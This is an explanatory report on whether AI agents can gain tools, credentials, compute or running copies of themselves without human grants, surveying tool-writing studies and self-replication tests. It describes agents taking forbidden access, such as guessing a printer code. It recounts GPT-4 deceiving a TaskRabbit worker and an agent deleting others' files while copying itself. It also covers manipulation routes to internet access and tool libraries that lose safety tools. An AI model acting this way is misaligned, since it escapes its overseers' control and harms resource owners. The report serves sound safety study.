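# Whether AI agents can expand their own affordances without human grants

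## What it means for an agent to gain abilities nobody gave it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action, until it finishes the task or something stops it. People use agents to repair programs, search the web and analyse data, and they give the agents some files, a few tools and perhaps an internet connection. The question is whether an agent can get more than people gave it, such as new software, passwords, computing power or a running copy of itself, and how often it does so when nobody has asked it to.

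For example, someone gives an agent a spreadsheet of rainfall figures and asks for a chart. The agent writes a short program that relies on a plotting library, which is ready-made software for drawing graphs. The program fails because the machine has no such library, so the agent downloads it from a public server, installs it, runs the program again and hands over the chart. The agent can now do something on that machine that it could not do a minute earlier, although nobody gave it the library or said the agent could install it. Most people would be pleased with the chart, and few would ask how the agent made it.

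### The parts and their names

The harness, called a "scaffold" in much of the literature, is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and permissions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing, compared the strongest models in a minimal harness with the strongest agents in the best harnesses built by outsiders. On programming tasks in late 2024, the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%, though the gap has since shown signs of closing.

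In the rainfall example, the harness gave the agent a shell, a command line through which it could run almost any program on its machine. The public server was a package repository, from which programmers install software components. The machine may well have been a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. If so, the sandbox allowed access to the repository.

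An agent may also lack credentials, MCP servers, compute or access to its own weights. A credential is a password, key or token that proves a right of access. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, so an agent can gain tools by connecting to a new server. Compute is the processors and memory that software needs to run, and large AI models need a lot of it. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model. An agent usually can't reach its own weights through its shell, because with commercial models the harness runs on one machine and exchanges text with a model on the developer's computers.

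*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes most of this by defining an agent system as Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ}), where Γ is the flow of control, ψᵢ the model at each node, Cᵢ its context (prompt and memory) and Wᵢ its set of tools. The system operates in an environment, which includes the user and, in the survey's example, a Linux shell. A self-evolving strategy is a function f that takes the system, the record τ of what it did and some feedback r, and returns an altered system: f(Π, τ, r) = Π′. An agent that writes itself a tool and keeps it has changed W to W′. The agent with the rainfall chart has the same list of tools as before. The change is in its environment, which now contains a plotting library, so someone monitoring only Π would miss the gain.

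### Affordances

To the agent, the repository was what psychologists call an affordance. James Gibson coined the term in a 1966 book and gave his best-known definition in 1979, describing affordances as what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. They depend on the animal as much as on the surroundings, so a flight of steps affords climbing to an adult but not to a crawling infant. Gibson also pointed out that people alter their surroundings to change what these afford them, which is close to what the agent did with the library. In 1988 Donald Norman, writing about design, narrowed the word to the possibilities that a user readily perceives, so that a chair affords sitting but hardly throwing. For agents the older, wider sense is more useful. The tools listed in a harness are like Norman's affordances, but the agent's surroundings may allow a great deal that is not on the list.

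The term came into AI evaluation with roughly Gibson's meaning. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, define available affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has. They then sort a system's capabilities by how these depend on affordances:

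- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all. A model in cold storage keeps its absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with affordances that it could eventually make available from where it stands.

They illustrate reachable capabilities with a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator. Drawing a rainfall chart with that library was likewise a reachable capability for the agent but not a contextual one. In these terms, how far agents can extend their own reach depends on the difference between the two sets. The definition does not address consent, so a free calculator and a stolen password both count as reachable.

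### Five ways of getting something nobody handed over

A grant is permission to use a resource. The agent's operator and the resource's owner can each give it, and they need not agree or even know of each other. The phrase "without human grants" is therefore ambiguous and covers at least five situations.

An agent can gain a new ability by building a tool from those it already has. Suppose someone asks an agent to sort four hundred recipes by cooking time and gives it a text editor and a programming language. The agent writes a small program that can interpret times such as "1 hr 20", and keeps the program for the next batch. The program is new, but the agent made it using only tools it had permission to use. Researchers have run many experiments in which agents write their own tools this way.

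An agent can gain an ability by using a granted tool for a purpose nobody intended. For example, an office lets an agent book meetings in the calendar. The agent has no memory between sessions, so it writes notes in the description of a future meeting and reads them the next morning. The calendar software allows this, but it is hard to say whether the office does, since nobody there considered the possibility.

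A third party may grant the ability. Suppose an agent planning a garden party needs a forecast, and it fills in a form to get a free key that a weather service gives to anybody who applies. The service has consented to the agent's access, though the person running the agent has never heard of it. The service may not have meant to consent to a machine, but its form has no question about that. The plotting library is the same kind of case, because the people who run public repositories offer their contents to everyone.

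Sometimes an agent gains an ability because an owner has left access open by mistake. Suppose a village library asks an agent for a list of overdue books. The agent comes across the page for editing the catalogue, which should require a librarian's password but doesn't, and corrects a misspelt title. It didn't bypass any security, but nobody had given it permission to edit the catalogue.

An agent can also gain an ability by taking access against the owner's will. Suppose the secretary of a tennis club has put a code on the colour printer and told the agent to use the black-and-white one. The agent guesses the code and prints the fixtures in colour.

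On any reading, this last agent acted without a grant. The recipe program counts as ungranted only if permission to use the ingredients does not cover what is made from them, and it would be odd to apply that rule to a carpenter who was given wood. Whether the calendar, the weather key and the catalogue were granted depends on whose permission counts and what the person would have said if asked. In practice, the hardest distinction to draw is between access that was merely available and access that was forbidden, because logs record what the agent did but seldom what the owner wanted. The five cases are also not ordered by harm, since a tactless email sent with a tool the agent was allowed to use can do more damage than a page of fixtures in colour.

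### Why a shell and a network amount to a general grant

A harness for a programming agent might provide tools to open a file, edit a file, search the web and run a command. The last of these gives the agent a shell, through which it can use every program on the machine that its account may run. If one of those is a programming language, the agent can write the programs it lacks. If the machine has a network connection, the agent can fetch programs that other people wrote, connect to MCP servers and sign up for services. Gao and colleagues define an agent's possible actions as whatever it can write together with whatever is in its tool set W. A shell in W therefore adds everything the agent can do through the machine and its connections, far more than a calculator would add.

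*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, distinguishes an affordance from a permission, which is an authorisation to use the affordance in a given way. An agent may be able to reach a social media site and read the posts there but lack permission to publish. The playbook recommends considering every action each affordance could enable, then using permissions to rule out the dangerous ones. Somebody could do that for a calendar in an afternoon, but nobody can do it for a shell with network access, because the possible actions include running programs that do not exist yet. The playbook also singles out permission to run arbitrary code as one that puts the agent's work out of its overseer's sight, so that the human is "practically no longer in the loop".

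Nobody gave the agent its plotting library, but somebody gave it the means to get almost any library, probably without thinking of it that way.

A general grant still has limits. The agent's account may have no right to change the system, the sandbox may block all but a few addresses, most things of value require a credential, and compute costs money. None of these limits appears in the harness's list of tools, so anyone who wants to know what an agent can reach has to inspect them one by one. Some are looser than they look. For example, a sandbox that blocks the whole internet except one package repository, which much ordinary programming work needs, still lets in an enormous amount of software. Sharkey and colleagues suggested a stricter arrangement, in which an agent must ask a human before it goes online, spends money, starts new copies of itself or runs code. However, a programming agent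 that has to ask before every run saves its user very little time.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Whether an agent obtains something depends on its capability, propensity and opportunity. Capability is what it can do when it is asked to and tries. Propensity is how often it does the thing without being asked. Opportunity is whether its surroundings allow it, and this depends on affordances, which Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes as determining which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express in its current situation. The agent with the rainfall figures was able to install a library, did so without instructions, and had a connection to the repository. Without that connection, it would not have produced the chart, even with the same capability and propensity.

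People often run these together. Self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of a model and its harness on another machine, is the usual example. The UK AI Security Institute reported that success rates on its tests of this rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It also reported no evidence so far of models attempting it spontaneously. Both statements can be true, since the tests asked for the behaviour and so measured capability. (They covered models released up to October 2025, which is some time ago in this field.)

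Propensity is much harder to establish than capability. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single success in any setting proves that a system has a capability, whereas a claim about its tendencies requires evidence from all the settings it might meet, or at least a representative sample, and the range is vast. Failures are also hard to interpret. If an agent in an experiment doesn't use a password, it may have been unable to use it, disinclined to use it, or unaware of it. Only disinclination would be any reassurance about how the agent would behave elsewhere.

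The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* separates the same factors. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter lists skill in using tools as a capability, "power-seeking" as a propensity, and access to tools and computational power as affordances. But its list of capabilities also includes self-replication and modifying the model's own implementation environment. A model that can do those things can change its own affordances. An agent can therefore create some of its own opportunity, and how much depends on its capabilities and propensities.

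### The argument from limited tools

People sometimes argue that current agents are safe partly because they have few tools. This argument assumes that agents cannot expand what their surroundings allow them to do. If that is true, even a model with dangerous skills and bad tendencies cannot do much harm, because the surroundings of most agents allow rather little. If it is false, an agent's initial limits may not last.

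Researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control over AI, or at what level, so Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to work on what lies outside the model, namely where people deploy it and what affordances and permissions it has. Each should be the minimum that the task requires. An agent without access to an email system cannot use its skill at email, however great that skill is. This advice is sound as far as it goes, and people can act on it now, but it assumes that an agent cannot add to the affordances it is given. Another of their examples shows that some affordances let an agent gain others. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

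The authors expect people to loosen such limits for profit or strategic advantage, and they think it plausible that much more advanced systems will persuade humans to loosen them further or will get around them on their own. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal for talking to researchers. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate them into giving it internet access. Both groups treat this as a problem for later systems. It also bears on one of the framework's main recommendations, that every proposal to change a system's affordances be audited. An agent that installs what it needs makes no proposal, so auditors have nothing to examine until after the installation.

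An agent would surely have to obtain more than a plotting library before the argument failed. A defender can grant that agents often pick up software and reply that the main safeguard was always control over compute, money, credentials and weights, which have owners who guard them. This reply seems right, and it means that evidence is needed on whether agents can obtain these guarded resources. Its weakness is that easy acquisitions may help with hard ones. For example, a free program may find a carelessly stored credential, and that credential may give access to an account with compute.

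Loss of control is a much larger event than any of this. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still judged current capabilities insufficient for it, and treated experiments on replication and similar abilities as evidence about component capabilities under particular conditions of model, harness, environment, task and budget. It also asked for continuous monitoring of systems with the strongest offensive cyber skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case they come to power fully autonomous cyber agents. But the argument from limited tools can fail long before any loss of control on that scale. It fails for a particular agent as soon as that agent obtains something important that its operators were relying on it not to have. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 is relevant to the argument because agents there went beyond what people had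 given them.

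## Experiments in which agents write their own tools

Writing a program is the least controversial way for an agent to gain an ability, because the agent takes nothing that belongs to anyone else. It is also fairly easy to study, because researchers can count the tools an agent writes, test them on new examples, and compare the agent with one that lacks them.

### From a missing ability to a saved tool

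Suppose a museum asks an agent to list the senders of 200 letters stored in a 1980s catalogue format that none of the agent's tools can read. The agent looks up the format on the web, writes a program to read it, and tests the program on one letter, correcting an error and trying again. This much is ordinary programming, but the agent then registers the program as a tool. It saves the program with a name, a description and a note of its inputs and outputs, so that it can call the program later like any other tool in its harness. It calls the tool for the second letter instead of writing new code, and revises the tool when letter 140 turns out to have two senders.

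Some systems reduce the first decision to a formula. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mem²Evolve*, write s for a subtask and M for the store of saved tools, and use the rule

Γ(s) = m* if sim(s, M) ≥ δ, and otherwise Create(s | E, Web).

Here sim measures how well the subtask matches what is in the store, m* is the best match, δ is a threshold, E is a set of notes on past successes and failures, and Web is the search results. The harness applies this rule, so the model never has to decide whether it needs a new tool. A low δ makes the agent use tools that fit badly, and a high one fills the store with near-duplicates.

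Systems differ in whether they keep a tool after the task ends. The idea of a lasting library came from *Voyager* (2023), in which an agent plays Minecraft and saves each thing it learns to do as a short program. Later programs build on earlier ones, and without the library the agent tended to stop progressing in the later stages. CREATOR, also from 2023, separated writing a tool from using it. According to *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026), neither CREATOR nor the more recent Live-SWE-agent keeps its tools for later tasks.

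### Live-SWE-agent: starting with only a shell

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, started from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about a hundred lines that gives the model only a shell. They kept its loop and changed the text the model reads. The opening instructions explain how to write a tool in Python, state that it need not be general-purpose, and ask for at least a simple one for editing files. After each command, the harness adds a reminder to review the work and consider whether a new tool would help. Each tool is a script that the agent saves and runs through the shell, so the official tool set, W in the notation of Gao and colleagues, never changes.

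The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in public software projects that an agent must fix from a written description. The tool-writing version solved more of them than plain mini-SWE-agent with each of four models, by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points. The best score, with Gemini 3 Pro, rose from 74.2% to 77.4%, and the average cost per problem never rose by more than 12 cents. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of 731 problems. SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of code and includes viewing and editing tools that people designed, solved 43.6% with the same model. The model therefore did slightly better with the rough tools it wrote during each task than with those engineers had built in advance. The scores are a year old, so only the comparisons matter now.

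Most of the tools search, display or edit code, but some suit only one problem. For example, an agent working on book-cataloguing software wrote a program that prints library records, stored in the MARC format, as readable text. Xia and colleagues argue that the agent could not have planned this tool at the start, because the need for it appears only once the work is under way.

The method needs a capable model. On a sample of fifty problems, the score of GPT-5-Nano, the weakest model in the study, fell from 44% to 14%. The model misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

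### Agents that write MCP servers

Alita, a 2025 system, makes its tools as MCP servers. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), it searches the web for code, copies public repositories, builds the environment they need and runs the result. *Phronix* (2026) reports that Alita scored 75.15% on the first attempt on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

Mem²Evolve adds a memory to this approach. A planner splits the task into subtasks, the rule above finds or creates a tool for each, and agents carry them out. Afterwards a language model judges the result without seeing the correct answer. It also writes test cases for each new tool and sends tools that fail back for repair. Tools that pass every test go into the library, and notes on what worked and what didn't go into E.

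Cheng and colleagues tested their system, Mem²Evolve, against others running on the same model, GPT-5-chat. Mem²Evolve started with only web search and a sandbox for running code. It averaged 70.24% over eight benchmarks, which included mathematics, travel planning and online shopping, while Alita averaged 63.78%. When they switched off tool creation, Mem²Evolve's average fell to 59.96%. On GAIA they report 76.31% for Mem²Evolve and 72.73% for Alita, but only the first figure is an unweighted average over the three difficulty levels. Alita's unweighted average would be 67.6%, which widens the gap from about 3.6 points to 8.7.

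The comparison with fixed tools overstates the benefit of tool creation, though. Agents that learned from experience but couldn't make tools scored below 20% on GAIA, but their only tool was web search, which is unusually little for a general assistant. OpenAI's Deep Research, whose developers supplied its tools, had scored 67.36%. It runs on a different model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the gain from self-made tools comes from making up for the lack of supplied ones.

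In *SEARL*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2026) encourage tool-making more directly. They give a small model a Python interpreter, a Wikipedia search and a special tool for creating MCP tools. During training, the model earns a reward each time it creates a tool in the required format, and another each time a tool runs successfully. The harness merges tools with similar descriptions and keeps those associated with the highest rewards. A model trained this way makes tools because it was rewarded for making them, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what other models would do unasked.

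### What agents do when nobody reminds them

Xia and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on fifty problems, removing their prompting in stages. The agent solved 76% with both the instructions and the reminders, 64% with the instructions alone, and 62% with neither. It wrote almost as many tools without the reminders (2.92 per problem, against 3.28), so the reminders probably improved the choice of tools more than they raised the number. Taken at face value, these results mean that nearly all of the benefit depended on the harness's reminders at every step. But each problem in this small sample is worth two points, and the sample exaggerates the benefit, since the full system led the plain one by 14 points here and by 4.8 points on all 500 problems.

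Newer models seem to need less encouragement. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a shell and a file system and set it 105 long tasks on a desktop computer. It saved at least one program in 89 of them. To file an expenses claim using emails and bank records, for example, it wrote an 18-line program to open an email by its subject and a 12-line program to search the bank's transactions, and called the two programs 13 times in total. Lu and colleagues describe this behaviour as emergent, but it is weak evidence about propensity because they designed the harness as a workspace for making tools. Of the 776 programs that the agent saved, it ran only 192 more than once, and the rest look more like scratch files than additions to a toolkit.

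Lu and colleagues also told the agent not to write files directly, and its average score dropped from 67.9% to 55.5%. The restriction also stopped the agent from keeping notes and editing documents through the shell, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the tools alone.

Agents may rarely use even the tools they keep. In *SelfSearch* (2026), agents revised their own code, including their tools, and then took ordinary tests. GPT agents used their text-search tools on 8.6% of the tasks and DeepSeek agents on 23.6%. They used tools for viewing part of a file more often, on 40.3% and 33.8% of the tasks respectively. The GPT agents had also built a tool for reading records of past runs. They never used it during the tests, though it may have helped them while they were revising their code.

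Researchers comment less on agents installing other people's software than on agents writing their own. Live-SWE-agent's instructions mention in passing that the agent can install a missing command. Lu and colleagues cite setting up Python packages as an example of work their agent did entirely through the shell, and Alita's method depends on copying repositories. The agent with the rainfall chart would have gone unnoticed in any of these experiments. Researchers who want to limit such downloads do it outside the agent. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires every task to declare whether its machine has no network, an open connection or a list of permitted addresses, because uncontrolled access would confound the results.

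### How good the tools are

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found no clear benefit from tool creation. They ran agents through sessions of eleven tasks. Some tasks required an ability that the supplied tools lacked, and later tasks required it again. An agent that wrote tools in one go, without checking them, completed 35.8% of the tasks that had a reliable marking scheme. An agent that never wrote tools completed 33.7%. Two agents with more careful designs, one of them modelled on CREATOR, each completed less than 30%. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

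The researchers then repeated the runs, kept the source code of all 222 tools and tried each tool on inputs the agent had not seen. They got no correct answers from 215 of the tools. Human-written programs passed all the tests, so the tests were fair. The agent had fitted each tool to the example in front of it. Such a tool can finish the current task, but it gives no error message when it is wrong about the next one.

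The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small, and the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than about eight points. Larger models can fail too. In a separate trial with a Claude Sonnet model, one session scored 95% while relying on a tool that failed every hidden test. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool-Genesis* that leading models of early 2026 struggled to write precise interfaces or working logic at the first attempt. Repair helps, and so do notes from earlier tasks. On GAIA, the share of Mem²Evolve's new tools that passed their first check rose from 32.7% without such notes to 51.0% with them.

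This matters much more for a library than for Live-SWE-agent, whose tools are discarded after each task and so have to work only once, on the agent's current problem.

The best comparison with human work concerns skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can open when a task calls for them. Li and colleagues tested agents on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software engineering. The agents worked without skills, with skills that people had written, or with skills they had written themselves in an earlier session, before attempting the task.

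| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier edition of the benchmark. Li and colleagues read some of the runs to find out why. In ten of twelve, the agent never opened the skills. In another case, writing the skill used up the time for the task. One self-written skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent relied on it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the benchmark's marking was later changed to accept that reading of the units. The clearest success hardly counts, because the agent had written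 the skill on the machine where the task would be marked and had produced something close to an answer key.

Getting agents to open their skills would not be enough to make them more accurate. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), which sets investment tasks, agents loaded skills they had written in 97.7% of episodes (excluding one model), but their accuracy rarely improved. Timing probably explains part of the contrast with Live-SWE-agent, because an agent that writes a tool partway through a task has already run into the difficulties that it would have had to guess beforehand.

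The newest result, from *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. An agent tries out its draft skill, studies the failures and writes up to four revised versions. A separate reviewer, which sees the evidence but not the agent's reasoning, accepts or rejects each one. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna scored 60.7% with skills from this process, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with ordinary self-written skills. The agent had earlier used the same method to improve the written procedure it follows in this process. With the unimproved procedure, the score was 55.9%.

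Agents can write skills that beat human-written ones on average if they get graded practice. Human-written skills still did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. The process also needs an automatic check to grade each attempt, and a lot of everyday work has no such check.

### Whether a tool adds anything to a shell

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the agents expanded their affordances, because the agents could already run any program they were able to write, including these tools. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, reading the museum's letters was a reachable capability from the start. Writing the tool made it a contextual capability but did not add to the set of reachable capabilities.

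Writing a tool doesn't give an agent new permissions. The tool runs under the agent's account, with the same network connection and budget. Unless it exploits a security flaw, it can't open a file that the account may not open. Experiments on tool-writing therefore do little to weaken the argument that guarded resources are what keep agents safe.

The objection is much weaker when applied to what agents achieve. Xia and colleagues cite a standard editing command that gives no error when the text it should replace is missing, so an agent can continue for some time as if it had changed the file. The editing tool that their agent wrote prints a warning in that case. Its search tool skips irrelevant folders and shows only the first twenty matches, so the model doesn't receive too much output. A single shell command could do nearly the same, but it would be long and easy to get wrong, and agents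 without the tool often took several steps to do a search. Each agent had at most 250 steps and $3 per problem, so wasted steps could keep it from finishing. With a third tool, which analyses Go programs, the agent fixed a problem that the best earlier system had failed to fix.

Keeping tools for later tasks improves performance further. Cheng and colleagues started Mem²Evolve with the tools and notes it had gathered on GAIA and tested it on seven other benchmarks. It did better than when it started with an empty memory, and about as well as when it had practised on a quarter of the benchmark being tested. They didn't test the tools and notes separately, so the tools may account for only part of the improvement.

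The sceptic's argument fails altogether when agents share tools, because it assumes that the agent could have written the program itself. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a different agent, given Voyager's library, solved tasks it could not solve before. It also describes Odyssey, a later Minecraft system with a human-written library. Without that library, a small model mostly failed to produce working code for exploring the game. *LLM×MapReduce-V3* (2025) describes AgentDistill, which passes collections of MCP tools to smaller agents and brings their performance close to that of large ones. A weak model with a shell has permission to run these programs but cannot write them, so a stronger agent's library gives it a real gain in power.

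### Libraries that nobody reviews

Sharing tools also spreads mistakes. *MCP-Zero* proposes that agents register each new tool they build for the whole community to use. If those tools resembled the ones Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested, most would be wrong.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways in which a growing library can become dangerous, beyond merely unreliable:

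- An agent may adopt a Trojan, a tool from outside that does something harmful besides its advertised job. A system that copies code from public repositories is plainly exposed to this.
- Selection may remove safety tools. If a library keeps whatever raises the agent's score, a tool that makes the agent stop and check will tend to drop out, without anyone having decided to remove it.
- Harmless tools may combine badly. One tool reads private files and another posts text to a website, and a reviewer who looked at them separately would pass both.

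*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that adding tools can also make an agent more brittle if nobody validates and documents them. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work on large skill libraries in which agents failed not only because the skills took up too much of their context, but also because they picked the wrong one.

Existing safeguards vary in strictness. SEARL compares tools by name and description when it merges them, which would not reveal that a program fails to match its description. Mem²Evolve runs tests, but a language model writes both the tools and the tests, so one misunderstanding could affect both. ASPIRE, a robotics system described in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, is stricter because a fresh agent has to reproduce a repair's success before the repair enters the shared library.

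Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recommend that developers keep the source code of every tool, test it on unseen inputs before each release, and count how often reuse ends in failure. Tao and colleagues want people to check what a skill does, and when an agent will open it, before deploying it, because an agent may run the skill's scripts without asking its user. Checking the skills in their own experiment would mean reading 83 sets of instructions and scripts across eight fields.

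## Tests of whether agents can copy themselves to new machines

An agent that writes a tool can do more on the machine it already has. To copy itself to another machine, it needs compute, credentials and, for commercial models, the weights, all of which are guarded. Self-replication is therefore a harder test of the argument from limited tools, whose defenders can dismiss a homemade search script but not a second agent running on someone else's hardware.

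Suppose an agent running on a computer in a university's geography department tries to copy itself to a machine in the physics department. That machine has a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most large models run. The agent first needs a way to log in. Then it has to transfer the model's weights, which can take up more than 100 gigabytes, and the harness, which is much smaller. It installs the supporting software, starts the model, starts the harness and connects the two. If only the last step fails, the weights are on the new machine but there is no second agent.

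Researchers began testing these steps in 2023, at first one at a time. In almost all the tests, they told the agent to copy itself, so the results concern capability, not propensity.

### The first tests, in 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says ARC wanted to know whether this program, on a rented server and with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC found it "ineffective" at these tasks. The finding was preliminary because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not have access to the version OpenAI later released, which could take in more text and sometimes solved problems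 better.

In a famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model made up the excuse that it had a vision impairment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring somebody. Humans therefore granted the affordance, although people often describe the episode as a machine getting past a barrier on its own.

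ARC's testing team later became METR, a separate organisation, and published its methods. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an agent's ability to do four things without help: make money, turn money into computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems and improve them, and notice when a strategy is failing and change it. They left out stealing the weights from the developer because weights can leak in other ways, and they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak.

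Researchers gave twelve tasks to three agents built on GPT-4 and one on Claude 1.3. All the tasks were easier than an agent copying itself to a new machine. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system. The best agent also made a phone call through an online service, listed the most-read BBC articles and looked up an Austrian election result. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

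The agents often failed for mundane reasons. One task was to install GPT-J, a freely available model, on a rented server, which is close to the middle step of replication. The most successful agent rented a large server and downloaded some relevant code. Another did not try a smaller server, and a third did not save the key file it needed to log in. The agents did worst when they had to deal with their own software. The Claude agent was asked to make sure that its harness would always restart after a crash. It guessed wrong about where the harness was and issued a command that would have shut the harness down if it had been running on that machine.

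When an agent refused a task, Kinniment and colleagues had a human overseer replace "I cannot complete this task" in its reply with a promise to make a plan, then let it continue. They did this to measure ability, not willingness. Later researchers handled refusals differently, which makes a large difference to their results.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate in the wild, but warned that their tests could not rule this out for the next generation. In 2024 METR ran an agent based on GPT-4o through 86 longer tasks meant to test prerequisites for such threats, and *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no significant gain over GPT-4.

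### RepliBench: scoring the parts

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources such as money and compute, obtaining model weights, setting up a copy on new compute, and persisting there. The areas contain 20 families of tasks, each scored separately. Some require an agent to pass the identity checks that financial services make on new customers, or to buy compute from a cloud provider. Testers can run these tasks without releasing a self-copying program, and a failure shows which skill the agent lacks.

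The rise from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025 is based on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and two models reached 60%. The five strongest models did best at obtaining compute and money, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute judged models unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper from the research group Palisade, cite another RepliBench result that sounds more impressive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but by a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

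pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which exceeds 50% as soon as p exceeds about 6.7%. An agent could therefore fail fourteen times out of fifteen and still reach that mark. Whether this matters depends on what a failure costs. An agent that can quietly try again needs only one success, while an agent whose first clumsy attempt sets off an alarm may never get a second.

Good scores on the parts do not add up to success at the whole. Let pᵢ be the chance of completing step i once the earlier steps are done. The chance of completing all k steps is then

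P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

If an agent must complete four steps to copy itself and has an independent 60% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all four is about 13%. That overall chance can never be higher than the chance of completing the weakest step, which an average over many tasks hides. In RepliBench, agents did worst in the last two areas, both of which are necessary for a working copy.

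Scores from component tests are not really the pᵢ in the formula, because researchers prepare a clean start for each step. An agent doing the whole job has to work with the results of its earlier steps, such as a half-configured machine, a context full of old error messages, or a password it didn't save. The agents in METR's 2023 tests lost track of credentials in this way. A real replicator would also have to stay undetected throughout, which scores for separate tasks can't measure.

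Component tests can also underestimate an agent, because they prescribe one method and an agent that fails with it may have another. An agent that cannot steal weights from a developer's servers may still be able to download a different, publicly available model. The remedy for both problems is to give the agent the whole task and see what happens.

### Copying with the login supplied

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether agents could copy themselves in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They counted a trial as a success only if the agent created a running copy on a separate machine, with the same functions as the original, that could keep running without it. This ruled out models such as GPT-4, because a copied harness would still send its text to OpenAI's computers and would stop working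 if OpenAI cut off access. They therefore used 32 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

Each agent worked in an isolated environment on a large server. The researchers instructed it to replicate itself and gave it the address of a login service and a working credential. Once the agent logged in, the service created a second environment with its own GPU. The agent had to work out the rest itself, which meant finding its own weights and program files, transferring them, installing the software and starting everything in the right order. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list, so the agent also had to notice what was missing. At the end, a tester sent the copy a greeting to see whether it would reply.

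Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. With only ten trials, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 89%. But one success is enough to show a capability, so the results establish that some open models of 2024 could copy themselves.

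Models with greater general ability tended to succeed more often. The correlation between a model's success rate and its average score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.69, and no model with an average below 39 succeeded. The agents also showed a persistence that METR's agents had lacked. In one run, the agent could not find the program that starts the model. It fixed a setting, guessed at the location of a file, read the file to find out why the guess was wrong, and searched the disk in two other ways until it found the right one. In a separate trial on a target with too little free space, an agent deleted existing files to make room, although its instructions had not mentioned other people's files.

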